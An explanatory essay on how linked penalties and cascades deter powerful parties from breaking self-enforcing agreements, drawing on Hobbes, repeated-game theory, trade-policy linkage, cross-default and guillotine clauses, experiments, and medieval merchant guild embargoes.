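# Cascading harms as a deterrent against powerful agents breaking agreements

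## Agreements without an enforcer and the basic condition for deterrence

Most agreements have an outside enforcer. If a tenant stops paying rent, for instance, a court can send bailiffs. Treaties between sovereign states have no such enforcer, and neither did many loans to medieval kings, whose lenders would have had to sue them before the kings' own judges. Economists call an agreement *self-enforcing* when each party keeps it out of its own interest, with no outside enforcer. A party can have such an interest because a breach would harm it elsewhere. For example, other agreements may lapse, other partners may pull out, lenders may refuse it credit, or its own economy may suffer. A *linked penalty* is a loss in one relationship that follows from a breach in another. A *cascade* occurs when each such loss helps cause the next.

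Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether losses of this kind can make a party keep its agreements. Since the 1950s, game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have analyzed the question mathematically. The hard case is the *powerful agent*, which its partners cannot force to comply and which can bear, avoid or outlast much of the loss they could impose.

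Parties sometimes choose to do without an enforcer. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan point out that the framers of international agreements, like people who write private contracts, can design them with or without an enforcer. They also point out that studies of private contracting give some evidence that coercive sanctions crowd out self-enforcement.

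Still, an agreement with no enforcer has a weakness, which David Hume illustrated with two farmers. One farmer's corn is ripe today and a neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain if the neighbour helped today and the early farmer returned the help tomorrow. But by tomorrow the early farmer will have the harvest in and would gain nothing by helping. The neighbour expects this and doesn't help, so both lose their corn. In *The Invisible Foole* (2009), the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf models this as a two-move game. The player who moves last does best to *defect*, meaning to break the agreement for private gain, so the other player doesn't help in the first place.

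### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

Thomas Hobbes described the same difficulty nearly a century before Hume. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), a character called the Foole grants that covenants exist and that people may call it injustice to break them, but he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable. He has in mind a breach that gains a man so much, such as a kingdom, that he can afterwards disregard everyone else's power. Hobbes's version of the problem was therefore already about powerful agents, or at least about people who become powerful through the breach.

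Hobbes asks whether it is reasonable to keep a covenant when the other party has already performed, or when some power could compel performance. He sets aside promises where neither side has any assurance that the other will perform, since he does not count these as covenants. He holds that an act is unreasonable if every sensible forecast has it ending in ruin, even if luck makes it profitable. Where no common power keeps people in awe, nobody can hope to survive by strength or wit alone, so everyone needs confederates. A man who breaks his covenant, and so declares that he thinks such conduct reasonable, gives every possible confederate a reason to exclude him. A society might still accept him, but only by mistake, and he cannot reasonably rely on such mistakes for his survival.

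In this argument, the injured party does not have to do anything, because the Foole's loss comes from people he has never cheated who learn about him from what he did to someone else. This is already an argument from spreading harm. Hobbes describes another way harm can spread when he discusses rebellion: a man who takes a crown by breaking faith teaches others to take it the same way. Hume later put the penalty for breaking a promise more bluntly, as "never being trusted again".

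I would not call the reply a refutation, and neither does Vanderschraaf.

Hobbes's reply to the Foole assumes that everyone needs confederates, but the Foole has chosen the one case in which a man might stop needing them. Hobbes answers that nobody can reasonably expect such an attempt to succeed, which is a claim about odds and could be false for a particular man at a particular time. (He treats truly irresistible power separately.) The reply also fits awkwardly with the rest of his system. Vanderschraaf (2007) notes in *Covenants and reputations* that if the fear of exclusion were always enough, people would not need a government to enforce their covenants, and Hobbes insists that they do. In the same chapter as the reply, Hobbes also says there must be a coercive power whose punishments are "greater than the benefit" of breach. So the reply must work only under some conditions, which Hobbes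 does not give.

### The deterrence condition

Game theorists look for those conditions with a *repeated game*, in which parties face the same choice each round and can base their conduct on earlier rounds. In Vanderschraaf's version, the Covenant Game, each of two parties can perform, double-cross the other, or boycott. If both perform, each gets 1. A party that double-crosses a performing partner gets 1 plus an extra gain, and the partner suffers a loss. If either boycotts, both get 0. Vanderschraaf includes the boycott because Hobbes and Hume expect people to shun a covenant-breaker, which is different from cheating him back. If the parties play only once, and double-crossing each other hurts them both, the only equilibrium is a mutual boycott, the same outcome as in Hume's example of the lost harvest.

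Repetition changes this because a breach now puts payoffs from later rounds at risk. How much that matters to a party depends on its *discount factor*, d, the weight between 0 and 1 that it puts on a payoff one round later compared with the same payoff now. Impatience and doubt about whether there will be a next round both lower d. Vanderschraaf interprets d as the probability that there will be a next round.

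Suppose that the partner answers any breach by withdrawing cooperation for good, a policy that game theorists call grim trigger. The defector then falls back on its *outside option*, whatever it can still secure for itself after its partners have stopped cooperating. Let v be what the agreement is worth to it per round over and above that outside option, and let G be the one-time gain from breach. The breach brings G now. It costs v in the next round, which counts as v × d today, then v × d² for the round after, and so on without end. The series d + d² + d³ + … adds up to d/(1−d), so breach does not pay as long as

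G ≤ v × d/(1−d).

This is the *deterrence condition* for a single agreement: the discounted loss must be at least as large as the gain. The economist Lester Telser made the same comparison in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), writing that a party stops if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. The equilibrium condition in *Covenants and reputations* rearranges into the same inequality when v is 1 and a partner is available in every round.

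Suppose d is 0.9. Then d/(1−d) is 9, so losing 1 per round, starting next round, is equivalent to losing 9 today. Agreements A and B are each worth 1 per round to a self-interested party. Breaking A would gain the party 12, which is more than 9, so it breaks A. Breaking B would gain it only 4, so it keeps B.

Solving the condition for d gives the minimum discount factor at which each agreement holds, G/(G+v). This is 0.8 for agreement B and about 0.923 for A. A falls short by 3 units of present loss, and the partner cannot impose that loss within A because it has already withdrawn everything it had to give. Any further loss must come from some other relationship, which is the reason for linking penalties. The simplest way to link them is to tie several agreements together.

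A temporary withdrawal can be enough to deter defection. In agreement B, the defector loses about 3.7 from a five-round boycott, which is too little, and about 4.2 from a six-round boycott, which is enough. Temporary punishment also makes allowance for mistakes. Vanderschraaf observes that if one offence brought permanent exclusion in a fallible community, everybody would eventually offend and nobody would deal with anybody. He prefers a rule from the economist Robert Sugden, under which an offender regains good standing after performing their side of the agreement a set number of times.

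An end date that everyone knows does more damage. If both parties know which round is the last, both defect in it, because no later round remains in which to punish them. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Vanderschraaf credits Gregory Kavka and Brian Skyrms with using this argument against Hobbes: if the parties have common knowledge of their rationality and of any upper limit on the number of their dealings, even a million, cooperation unravels in all of them. The argument is valid but makes strong assumptions about the players. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, report that anecdotes and experiments both suggest that players cooperate in long but finite games, and they prove that a small doubt about whether the other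 player is "rational" in the textbook sense can restore cooperation.

The same paper discusses a more general result, the folk theorem. If players are patient enough, any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than its reservation value can persist as an equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing only its own conduct. A player's reservation value is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. The proof is similar to the calculation above. Everyone plays their part in the outcome until somebody deviates, and the rest then hold the deviator to its reservation value forever. If players are patient enough, this loss outweighs any brief gain from deviating. The theorem doesn't determine which outcome the players will reach. Universal distrust is also an equilibrium, as are arrangements in which some parties exploit others some of the time.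 Following Skyrms, Vanderschraaf concludes that the theorem implies only that keeping covenants can be prudent, whereas Hobbes wanted to show that it must be.

### From retaliation to a cascade

The deterrence condition so far involves only two parties. Telser (1987) makes that restriction explicit in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, where one party's only recourse when the other violates the terms is to end the agreement. This direct retaliation can never take away more than the injured party was contributing. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, studies communities whose members change partners over time and where defection against one member brings sanctions from others. Such a linked penalty becomes a cascade when one loss causes further losses, as when a borrower's default frightens off its suppliers and the lack of supplies then ruins its remaining credit.

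A cascade deters only if others notice the breach and react to it, their reaction harms the defector, and the defector foresees all this before acting.

Noticing a breach is harder than Hobbes allowed, because others must learn both that someone broke an agreement and who did. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, show that a folk theorem can survive when players see only noisy public results of one another's conduct, but their central condition is that a deviation by one player must not produce the same pattern of results as a deviation by another. In *Covenants and reputations*, the whole community learns of a breach with some probability q, so the expected loss from a breach is multiplied by q. Agreement B would then need 9 × q to be at least 4, so it fails once q drops below about 44 per cent.

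Gossip may not be enough to keep that chance up. Vanderschraaf used a computer model by Richard Gaylord and Louis D'Andria in which simulated traders, half of them honest and half willing to cheat, wander over a grid and swap blacklists when they deal with each other. As long as the lists were truthful, the cheats did far worse over 500 rounds. When he let the cheats add their own victims to the lists, honest traders began to shun innocent people, and the cheats came out ahead. This is a toy model, and real traders can weigh a source's record, but the flaw is general. Vanderschraaf concludes that reputation deters reliably only where some institution, such as a credit bureau, makes it common knowledge who is in good standing.

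Even a breach that everyone knows about may bring no reaction. If the others keep their covenants whatever happens, the Foole's best policy is to exploit them, and until the first breach their community looks just like one that would punish. If hardly anybody keeps covenants, there is little cooperation to withdraw. Punishers also have to give something up to react, so a prospective defector has to judge whether the threat of punishment is credible.

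How much a boycott harms a defector depends on the defector's outside option, meaning how well it could do without the people boycotting it. If it never needed them, the boycott is only an inconvenience. Hobbes's argument therefore relies on his claim that every man needs confederates.

Foresight is easy to overlook because a cascade can ruin a defector who did not see it coming, but unforeseen losses do not deter. The deterrence condition therefore uses the loss the party expects beforehand, discounted for any doubt about the earlier links. Suppose that in agreement B the party puts the chance of discovery at 0.7 and the chance of a reaction, given discovery, at 0.6. Each link will probably hold, but the chance that both do is only 0.42. The expected loss is then 3.78, which is less than the gain of 4, so the party breaks the agreement.

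### Ways of being powerful

The plainest kind of power is safety from force. Hobbes thought that no human being had it, because the weakest could kill the strongest by plotting in secret or by joining with others in the same danger (*Leviathan*, chapter 13). On that view, a strong man's safety depends on others not combining against him. States and organisations may differ more widely in strength than individuals do. If so, the equality Hobbes relied on has to be argued for case by case.

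A party that nobody can attack may still be deterred, however, because the deterrence condition only requires its partners to stop cooperating. If it depends on others for credit, labour or allies, its v is large and it has a lot to lose. Independence is a separate kind of power, since v shrinks as a party's outside option improves. Fudenberg and Maskin's reservation value sets a hard limit, because no equilibrium, repeated or not, can leave a player with an average payoff below it. No threat can therefore sustain an agreement that pays a party less than it could secure against everyone's opposition.

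A strong party may also have more to seize, which raises G. The Foole's kingdom weakens deterrence more than a large G alone would, because taking it also improves his outside option. Once he has the crown, he needs his old confederates less, so he loses less by betraying them. The simple condition misses this because it holds v fixed.

A party that can hide its breaches or blame them on someone else is less likely to be discovered, so it may also escape punishment, even if it is quite weak in other respects. In Plato's *Republic*, a shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to kill a king and take his throne. Vanderschraaf points out that the ring did not make him invulnerable.

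A party's staying power can weaken or strengthen deterrence. Large reserves weaken it by letting the party outlast a boycott that its partners will eventually abandon. But a party that expects to be around for a long time, and cares about that future, has a high discount factor, so a permanent loss matters more to it. At d = 0.95, a permanent loss of 1 per round has a present value of 19, which is enough to make the party that would have broken agreement A keep it.

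A powerful party may also lose its power. Vanderschraaf cites Thucydides' history, in which the islanders of Melos warn a much stronger Athens that it may one day be helpless itself and suffer for how it treated them. He thinks events proved the Melians right, but concedes that such stories are weak evidence. This risk adds to a party's expected loss from breaking an agreement only to the extent that the party believes it might lose its power and that others will remember what it did.

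## Tying several agreements together

In the running example, the party broke agreement A because it gained 12 from the breach and lost only 9. Suppose the same two parties also have an agreement B. If one party breaches A, its partner can then withhold cooperation under B as well as A, and the two can write into the terms that a breach of either agreement makes the other lapse. This is the simplest kind of cascade, because the parties settle in advance which loss follows from which breach, and no outsider has to hear of the breach or react to it.

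At a discount factor of 0.9, the party would lose 9 if A ended and another 9 if B ended, for a total of 18. Breaking both agreements would gain it 16, with 12 from A and 4 from B. It therefore keeps both, although it would have broken A if A had stood alone. Linking the agreements works because B had more deterrence than it needed. The party would have lost 9 and gained only 4 by breaking B alone, which left a surplus of 5, and 3 of that surplus now cover the shortfall in A.

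Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, analysed firms that compete with each other in several markets at once. Firms that collude keep their prices high, and each could win customers by undercutting the others. No court will enforce a bargain of that sort. Two firms that meet in two markets can answer undercutting in either one with a price war in both. The deterrence condition then applies to the sum of the agreements:

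G_A + G_B ≤ (v_A + v_B) × d/(1−d).

Solving for d gives a minimum discount factor of about 0.889 for the linked pair, between the 0.8 that B needs alone and the 0.923 that A needs alone.

Economists have looked for this effect in cement, airlines, hotels, mobile telephony and banking. Some of their results fit the theory, as Laferrière, Montez and colleagues (2021) report in *Multigame contact and cooperation*. But firms choose which markets to enter, so those that compete in several of the same markets may have other things in common that would have kept prices high anyway.

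### Why a defector breaks everything at once

Linking the agreements increases the temptation to break them as well as the penalty. If the party breaks A, it gains 12 but will lose B from the next round, whatever it does in B today. It then has no reason to keep to B for one more round, so it breaks B too and gains another 4. *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão, 2002) applies the same reasoning to governments. A government that breaks an agreement on environmental taxes, and knows that its partner will retaliate with tariffs too, does best to raise its own tariffs in the same round.

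Linking agreements can lead a party to break one it would otherwise have kept. Suppose the gain from breaching A rises to 15. The total gain is now 19 against a loss of 18, so the party breaks both agreements, although it would have kept B if the two were separate. With B's gain fixed at 4, the linked agreements can withstand a gain from A of up to 14, whereas A alone can withstand only 9. Linking therefore preserves A when its gain is between 9 and 14, but above 14 it causes B to fail without saving A. Laferrière and colleagues think that a casual reader of the earlier literature might miss this danger. Partners who knew the gain exactly could avoid it by leaving the agreements separate, but they usually have to guess how tempted the other side is, and the temptation may grow after they have signed.

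A second danger is mistaken punishment. Laferrière and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Thomas and Willig on how, when partners observe each other's conduct imperfectly, a false alarm in one dealing brings punishment in all of them. If each of two agreements has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm per round, linking them creates a nearly 10 per cent chance per round that a false alarm will end both.

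Timing can make the link much stronger. Suppose the partner sees what the party did in A before B falls due in the same round. The party then can't gain from breaking both. If it breaks A, it loses 1 from B in the current round and 18 later, for a total of 19, so it would keep A even if breaking it brought a gain of 15. Keeping A and then breaking B is no better, since that brings only 4. Partners who can stagger their dealings, with the most tempting one first, therefore get more deterrence from the same agreements.

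### When linking adds nothing

Linking two copies of A does not make them hold. A party that breaks both gains 24 and loses 18, so the punishment falls short of the temptation by the same proportion as with one copy. Two linked copies of B hold, but they would also hold separately. Bernheim and Whinston proved the general result, and *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi 2018) restates it for governments. If the governments are alike, and the issues are alike and do not affect each other, linking the issues adds as much to the temptation as to the punishment.

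Tying agreements together can deter a powerful agent only if it still depends on its partners in at least one of them. If it could comfortably do without them in every agreement, there is no surplus for the link to use. Tying ten such agreements together multiplies both its gain from betrayal and its loss by ten, so the ratio between them stays the same.

Linking agreements can also help when the parties' positions differ. Two states might share two rivers, with each state upstream on one and downstream on the other. If each river has its own treaty, the upstream state gains by polluting and loses nothing on that river when the treaty collapses, so neither treaty holds. If a breach on one river ends restraint on both, each state risks its own drinking water by polluting the other's. Limão describes a 1994 model by Cesar and de Zeeuw with this structure, in which separate retaliation on each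 issue sustains no cooperation, but linked retaliation can sustain it on both.

Linking two agreements can help even when they are exactly alike, if losses hurt more as they accumulate. Spagnolo's *On Interdependent Supergames* considers firms with *concave* objectives, meaning that an extra unit of profit matters less to them when profits are high and more when they are low. Taxes, managers' pay and the cost of raising money all tend to have this effect. Spagnolo shows that meeting the same rivals in several markets then always makes collusion easier, and may even sustain it in every market when it would otherwise fail in all of them.

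In an invented example with the same two copies of A, the first gain is still worth 12, but a second gain in the same round is worth only 7, because the party has less use for it. Losing the first agreement is still a loss of 9, but losing the second is a loss of 11, because the party has less to fall back on. Breaking the linked pair now would bring a gain of 19 and a loss of 20, so both copies hold. Without the link, the party would break one copy now and the other in a later round. It would gain 12 each time, since the gains no longer come together, and lose 9 and then 11. The link helps here by forcing the party to take both gains and both losses at once.

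How much this matters for a strong party depends on its reserves. Spagnolo has in mind the kind of firm that could easily absorb the loss of one market but would go bankrupt if it lost five. If the firm could easily absorb the loss of all five, its losses add up, and the earlier result applies.

### Trade and other issues

Governments must decide whether to link trade to other matters, such as pollution or labour standards. (Henry Kissinger's policy of tying the United States' dealings with the Soviet Union to Soviet conduct elsewhere was also called linkage.) Conconi describes three types of linkage, as classified by the economist Giovanni Maggi (2016). Under *negotiation linkage*, governments negotiate several issues together. Under *participation linkage*, they threaten a state with sanctions in one area to make it join an agreement in another. Under *enforcement linkage*, they punish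 a violation in one area with sanctions in other areas. Enforcement linkage is the form that deters a state from breaching an agreement it has already signed.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) allows some linking of agreements. Limão notes that Ecuador won the right to ignore its intellectual property obligations towards the European Union, in retaliation for the EU's policy on banana imports. The link helped a small party in this case, though strong parties can make linked threats too. Ecuador bought too little from Europe for its tariffs to hurt much, but ignoring European rights in sound recordings, industrial designs and protected regional product names could have cost European companies more. Ecuador settled without using the right.

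Limão (2005) examines whether more linking of this kind would increase cooperation or only move it from one issue to another. In his model, two countries each set a tariff on imports and a tax on polluting production. Without an agreement, each sets its tariff too high and its pollution tax too low, because some of the harm falls on the other country. They can agree to lower tariffs and higher pollution taxes, but only as far as the deterrence condition allows.

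Governments in this model can cooperate to different degrees, whereas the parties in the running example could only keep Agreement B or break it, which left its surplus unused. Governments with a surplus on tariffs would ordinarily have used it already to cut tariffs further. To support higher pollution taxes with the threat of tariff retaliation, they have to free up some of that surplus by letting tariffs rise a little, which makes the tariff agreement less tempting to break. Limão proves that this happens whenever the two policies are independent of each other and one is easier to enforce than the other. If tariffs are easier to enforce, linking the agreements raises pollution taxes but also raises tariffs.

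The exchange can still be worth making. When trade is free, adding a very small tariff does almost no harm, while slightly raising a pollution tax that is much too low does real good. Limão shows that the two governments, by their own measure of welfare, never do worse under the best linked agreement than under separate ones. But consumers of imported goods may do worse, because they pay both the higher tariff and the higher tax.

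Linking two agreements increases cooperation on both issues when a government gains less from breaking both than the sum of what it would gain from breaking each alone. For example, when a country that makes cars raises its tariff on foreign ones, its own factories produce more and pollute more. If its government cares enough about pollution, it then has less to gain from also cutting its pollution tax. The smaller combined gain lets the governments lower tariffs and raise pollution taxes at the same time.

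Limão finds that linking agreements adds cooperation only if pollution crosses borders, governments give it a lot of weight, and import-competing industries don't have too much political influence. If those industries are powerful, their government also wants to lower the tax on the larger protected industry, so one breach makes the other more attractive. He also infers that linking is unlikely to add cooperation for poor countries that put little weight on pollution.

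*Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* and Limão's analysis both find that linking agreements helps when a second breach is worth less to a party that has already committed the first. Their conclusions seem opposed because they apply "substitutes" and "complements" to different things. The former finds that linking strengthens enforcement when issues are substitutes and weakens it when they are complements, whereas Limão's result requires complements. Limão's complements are the levels of the tariff and the tax, and a government cheats by raising one and lowering the other, so each breach makes the other less valuable.

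*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) examines whether governments could use trade to support a public good such as a stable climate, which everyone enjoys whether or not they help pay for it. Linking the two could help because cooperation on trade is less vulnerable to free riding, but Barrett and Dannenberg conclude from simple theory that the link is at best a coordination game, in which each government does well to go along only if it expects the others to.

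Many links in trade agreements are weaker than they look. Conconi cites Horn and colleagues (2010), who compared 14 EU and 14 US trade agreements. The EU's agreements had almost four times as many provisions on matters outside the WTO's remit, such as labour and the environment, but many of these were not legally enforceable. A government would have little reason to fear that breaking an unenforceable provision would harm its trade.

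### Two clauses at work

Lenders routinely link agreements in writing. Under a *cross-default* clause, a borrower that defaults on one debt is also in default on another, even if it has made every payment on the second. The second lender may then demand early repayment of its whole loan. Lenders want this protection because a borrower in trouble could otherwise practice *selective defection*, paying the lenders it still needs and defaulting on the rest. The clause also means a lender doesn't have to wait while others seize the borrower's assets.

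Cross-default goes further than the arrangement between Bernheim and Whinston's two firms, because it links agreements with different partners. It can also cause a cascade, since each demand for early repayment leaves the borrower less able to meet the next. Contracts often limit cross-default for that reason. Some set a minimum amount below which a missed payment doesn't trigger it. Others contain a *cross-acceleration* clause, which applies only once another lender has demanded early repayment.

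In December 2021, a subsidiary of the Chinese property developer Evergrande failed to pay 82.5 million dollars of bond interest before a grace period ended. Cross-default clauses then exposed about 19 billion dollars of the group's international bonds to demands for immediate repayment, more than 200 times the missed sum. The clauses did not prevent the default, because Evergrande was running out of cash. Such clauses can deter a borrower that is able to pay but would rather not, but if the borrower can't pay, they only bring its collapse forward. This is one reason lenders often waive their right to demand immediate repayment.

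Switzerland's treaties with the European Union contain a blunter link. In 1999 Switzerland, which is not an EU member, signed seven agreements with the EU on the free movement of persons, technical barriers to trade, public procurement, agriculture, land transport, air transport and research. If either side terminates one of them, the others cease to apply six months later. The Swiss call this the guillotine clause. It suited the EU because Swiss voters were most likely to turn against free movement and would most want to keep access to the European market.

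In February 2014, 50.3 per cent of Swiss voters backed an initiative for immigration quotas, which the free movement agreement does not allow. Imposing quotas unilaterally would have put all seven agreements at risk. In December 2016 the Swiss parliament passed a law that gave local job-seekers some priority but set no quotas. In September 2020, 61.7 per cent of voters rejected an initiative to end free movement, after its opponents had campaigned hard on the loss of the other agreements. The clause probably helped the opponents, but some voters will have valued free movement for its own sake, and the result doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

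The guillotine clause applies only if a state terminates an agreement, and a state can breach one without terminating it. After the 2014 vote, Switzerland held off extending free movement to Croatia, which had just joined the EU. The clause did not apply, but the EU restricted Swiss participation in its research programme. It restored full participation after Switzerland ratified the extension in 2016. The threat of a smaller penalty like this may be more credible, because the EU would also lose something if all seven agreements lapsed.

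In December 2024, negotiators for the two sides concluded a new package that formalizes such intermediate penalties. If one side loses an arbitration and does not comply, the other may take compensatory measures in the agreement concerned or in another agreement on access to the EU's internal market, and arbitrators can review whether those measures are proportionate. The package keeps the guillotine clause for the 1999 agreements. The Swiss parliament must approve the package, and opponents can force a popular vote on it.

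### Laboratory tests

Clauses and treaties do not allow a clean comparison, because nobody can observe the same parties with and without the link. Laboratory experiments can come closer. In the best-designed one so far, *Multigame Contact* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2024), 436 students in Lausanne each played two repeated games in parallel.

In both games, two players who cooperated earned 135 points each, and two who defected earned 60 each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 216 in the "hard" game and 144 in the "easy" one, while the cooperator earned 45. Mutual cooperation therefore earned each player 75 points a round more than mutual defection in both games, but the one-time gain from defecting against a cooperator was 81 points in the hard game and only 9 in the easy one. Some students played both games with the same partner. Others had a different partner in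 each, so neither partner could punish a defection in the other game.

Every match lasted at least three rounds, after which a computer decided at random whether it continued. The chance of another round, which serves as the discount factor, was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the group. In theory, the minimum needed to sustain cooperation is 0.11 for the easy game, 0.52 for the hard game alone and 0.38 for the linked pair, according to Laferrière, Montez and colleagues' slides for *Multigame Contact*. So at 0.5, students should have been able to sustain cooperation in the hard game only if they had the same partner in both games.

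Having the same partner in both games did not raise average cooperation at any of the three settings. At the 0.5 setting, however, students with a single partner reached mutual cooperation in both games in 24 per cent of cases, against 14 per cent for those with two partners. They also more often failed to reach it in either game (58 per cent against 53), and less often reached it in the easy game alone (17 per cent against 26). Some pairs used the link to achieve cooperation in the hard game, while others lost cooperation in the easy game because of it, much as B is lost in the running example when A becomes too tempting.

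The students' reactions to a breach help to explain why the gains were so modest. Laferrière and colleagues looked at students who had cooperated in both games and then had a partner defect in one. At 0.5, 25 per cent of the students with a single partner responded by defecting in both games, compared with 15 per cent of those with two partners. Of the students with a single partner, another 45 per cent defected in just one game and 30 per cent kept cooperating in both. The theory assumes that a breach of one agreement always brings down the other, so a student who expected these milder responses had less to fear from defecting than the formula implies.

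The researchers then ran a second experiment with 128 new participants and a continuation chance of 0.5. Students played the hard game and saw its result before playing the easy one. Staggering the games this way lowers the theoretical minimum continuation chance for the linked pair to 0.06. Linking the games had a larger effect than in the first experiment. Students with one partner reached mutual cooperation in both games in 41 per cent of cases, against 23 per cent for those with two partners. Students with one partner also cooperated significantly more in the hard game.

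Yet they also more often failed to reach mutual cooperation in either game, in 49 per cent of cases against 40, and the overall cooperation rates of 60 and 57 per cent did not differ significantly. Players punished defection in one game by defecting in the other more readily than before. When a pair had cooperated in the hard game but one player then defected in the easy game, about half of the victims defected in the next hard game, according to the online appendix by Laferrière and colleagues. Among students with separate partners, no more than about a quarter did.

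Earlier experiments had mixed results. Phillips and Mason (1992) found support for Bernheim and Whinston, although Limão points out that cooperation rose in one of their markets and fell in the other, so linking the markets may only have shifted cooperation from one to the other. Güth and colleagues (2016) found no effect, and Yang, Kawamura and Ogawa (2016) found that contact in two games reduced cooperation. Laferrière and colleagues fairly object that Yang's team compared people playing one game with people playing two, so the extra complexity could have caused the drop.

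Laferrière and colleagues say their result puzzles them. In theory, having the same partner in both games should never make players worse off, because they can drop a link that hurts them and treat the games separately. One possible explanation is that no player can drop the link alone. After a quarrel in the hard game, a student who wants to keep cooperating in the easy one still has to expect the other student to want the same, and the quarrel is a reason to doubt that.

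## Collective withdrawal by the injured party's peers

A cross-default clause gives a borrower's other lenders a written right to act after a breach. Medieval merchants who traded abroad rarely had such firm protection. A foreign ruler who had promised them safety could later take their goods, or let his subjects take them, and the merchants could expect little help from home. In or shortly before 1241, a Flemish merchant in Boston, England, accused an English trader of not repaying a loan. English merchants broke into the Flemings' lodgings, beat the lender and five others, put them in the stocks and took the group's silver and money. Such episodes also hurt rulers by driving trade away. Edward I complained in 1283 that many foreign merchants stayed away from England for lack of protection, and that this harmed the whole kingdom.

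Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argue that merchant guilds solved this problem for both sides. A guild was an association of traders, usually from one town or region, that could threaten a ruler with the loss of all its members' business. Greif (2006), in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, sets out the model and the history at length. He leaves force mostly aside because stone castles gave defenders the advantage until the fifteenth century and attacking a distant port was expensive and risky, so merchants relied mainly on refusing to come and trade.

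### Why one merchant's boycott fails

In the model, a ruler deals with a large number of identical merchants. If x of them come in a round, the total value of their trade is f(x), which rises with x up to an efficient number x* and then falls. The ruler takes a share τ of this value in tax and spends a share c on protecting the merchants, so he keeps (τ − c) × f(x). He can cheat by taxing some merchants without protecting them. Greif also uses the money saved this way to represent confiscated goods.

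Suppose the ruler cheats a small fraction ε of the merchants. He saves ε × c × f(x) now. If only the victims stay away afterwards, he loses his net revenue on whatever their trade added to the total. That comes to ε × (τ − c) × x × f′(x) per round, where f′(x) is the value that one more merchant adds. With d as the discount factor, the deterrence condition is

c × f(x) ≤ (τ − c) × x × f′(x) × d/(1−d).

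At x*, trade is at its peak, so gaining or losing one merchant makes no difference and f′(x*) is zero. The right-hand side is then zero too, so the ruler gains by cheating a few merchants however patient he is. Under the folk theorem, patience can usually sustain cooperation, but it can't here because each victim's future business is worth nothing to the ruler.

For an invented example, let f(x) be 2x − x²/100. The value of trade peaks at 100, when there are 100 merchants. The ruler taxes trade at 10 per cent, spends 8 per cent on protection and has a discount factor of 0.9. He saves 0.08 by cheating one merchant. If that merchant never returns, the value of trade falls from 100 to 99.99, and the ruler's loss has a present value of 0.0018.

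Word of mouth may not be enough to deter the ruler from cheating a merchant. If four other merchants hear what happened and join the victim in staying away, the loss rises to 0.045, which is still too little. Greif proves that no fixed number of informed friends per victim is enough at x*. In the proof, each merchant is vanishingly small, so his friends are always a negligible share of the trade. With only 100 merchants, a boycott by seven would deter the ruler from cheating one of them. The result therefore applies best to busy ports, where a merchant's friends account for a tiny part of the traffic.

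If every merchant leaves after any breach, the ruler's loss depends on the average merchant's trade instead of the last one's, and the condition becomes

c ≤ (τ − c) × d/(1−d).

In the example, 0.08 is well below 0.18, so the condition holds. Even a ruler who cheated all 100 merchants at once would gain 8 and lose 18.

### How a ruler can split an embargo

A universal embargo is hard to maintain because it makes each merchant who breaks it more valuable to the ruler. When few merchants come, each one adds a lot to the ruler's revenue, which he would lose by cheating that merchant. He can therefore credibly promise to protect embargo-breakers, although the same promise would have been worthless when the port was full. In the example, he can credibly protect up to 71 merchants whose only way to punish him is to refuse to return.

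Suppose the ruler cheats 25 of the 100 merchants, which saves him 2 at once. His loss depends on who stays away:

| Who stays away afterwards | Trade that remains | Present value of the ruler's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 25 victims | 93.75 | 1.1 |
| All except 71 merchants who break the embargo | 91.6 | 1.5 |
| All merchants | 0 | 18 |

A ruler profits from breaking an agreement with merchants unless nearly all of them join the embargo. This gives him a reason to cheat some merchants and keep trading with the rest, whom he treats better because he now needs them more.

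On paper, an embargo could hold with nobody enforcing it. The ruler would cheat anyone who traded during the embargo, because he would expect no merchants in later rounds whatever he did. The merchants would foresee this and stay at home. Greif finds this hard to believe, since it requires a ruler desperate for trade to rob the first merchant who brings him some. (Any punishment that both sides would gain by dropping has a similar weakness.)

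Guilds dealt with the problem by punishing their own members. A guild often had a monopoly of retail trade in its home town and exemption from local tolls, and an expelled merchant lost his share of both. Under Flemish rules of 1240, a merchant who defied a ban on trading with another town could no longer sell, lodge or eat with the others, or ship his cloth with theirs. Anyone who ignored the exclusion paid a five-shilling fine. The linked penalty that deterred the ruler thus relied on further linked penalties among the merchants.

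Genoa's authorities checked compliance closely. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, on the route to the Persian Gulf, confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders, and Genoa declared an embargo against Tabriz. Three years later the Genoese merchant Tommaso Gentile fell ill in the Pamir mountains on his way to China and took the shortest road home, which ran through Tabriz. His father had to explain this to the board of overseas trade. The board acquitted Tommaso because illness had forced him to take that road and he had carried no merchandise.

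### Sicily, Norway and Bruges

In about 1050, the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged the Maghribis, a network of Jewish traders, a 10 per cent tariff, double the rate that Islamic law specified. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he withdrew the extra tariff. They managed this without a formal guild, but the tariff fell on all of them, so none had a special reason to stay loyal to the ruler, and they had a rival port to go to.

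German merchants obtained trading privileges in Bruges in 1252 and formed a *Kontor*, an association of the Germans in the city. Bruges kept violating these privileges, so in 1280 the Germans and most other foreign merchants moved their business to Aardenburg. They returned after two years of negotiation and a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the other foreigners, including the well-organised Italians and Spaniards, but ignored its agreement with the Germans. Greif argues that this happened because the Kontor had authority only over Germans who were in Bruges, so it could not stop other Germans from coming to trade during an embargo.

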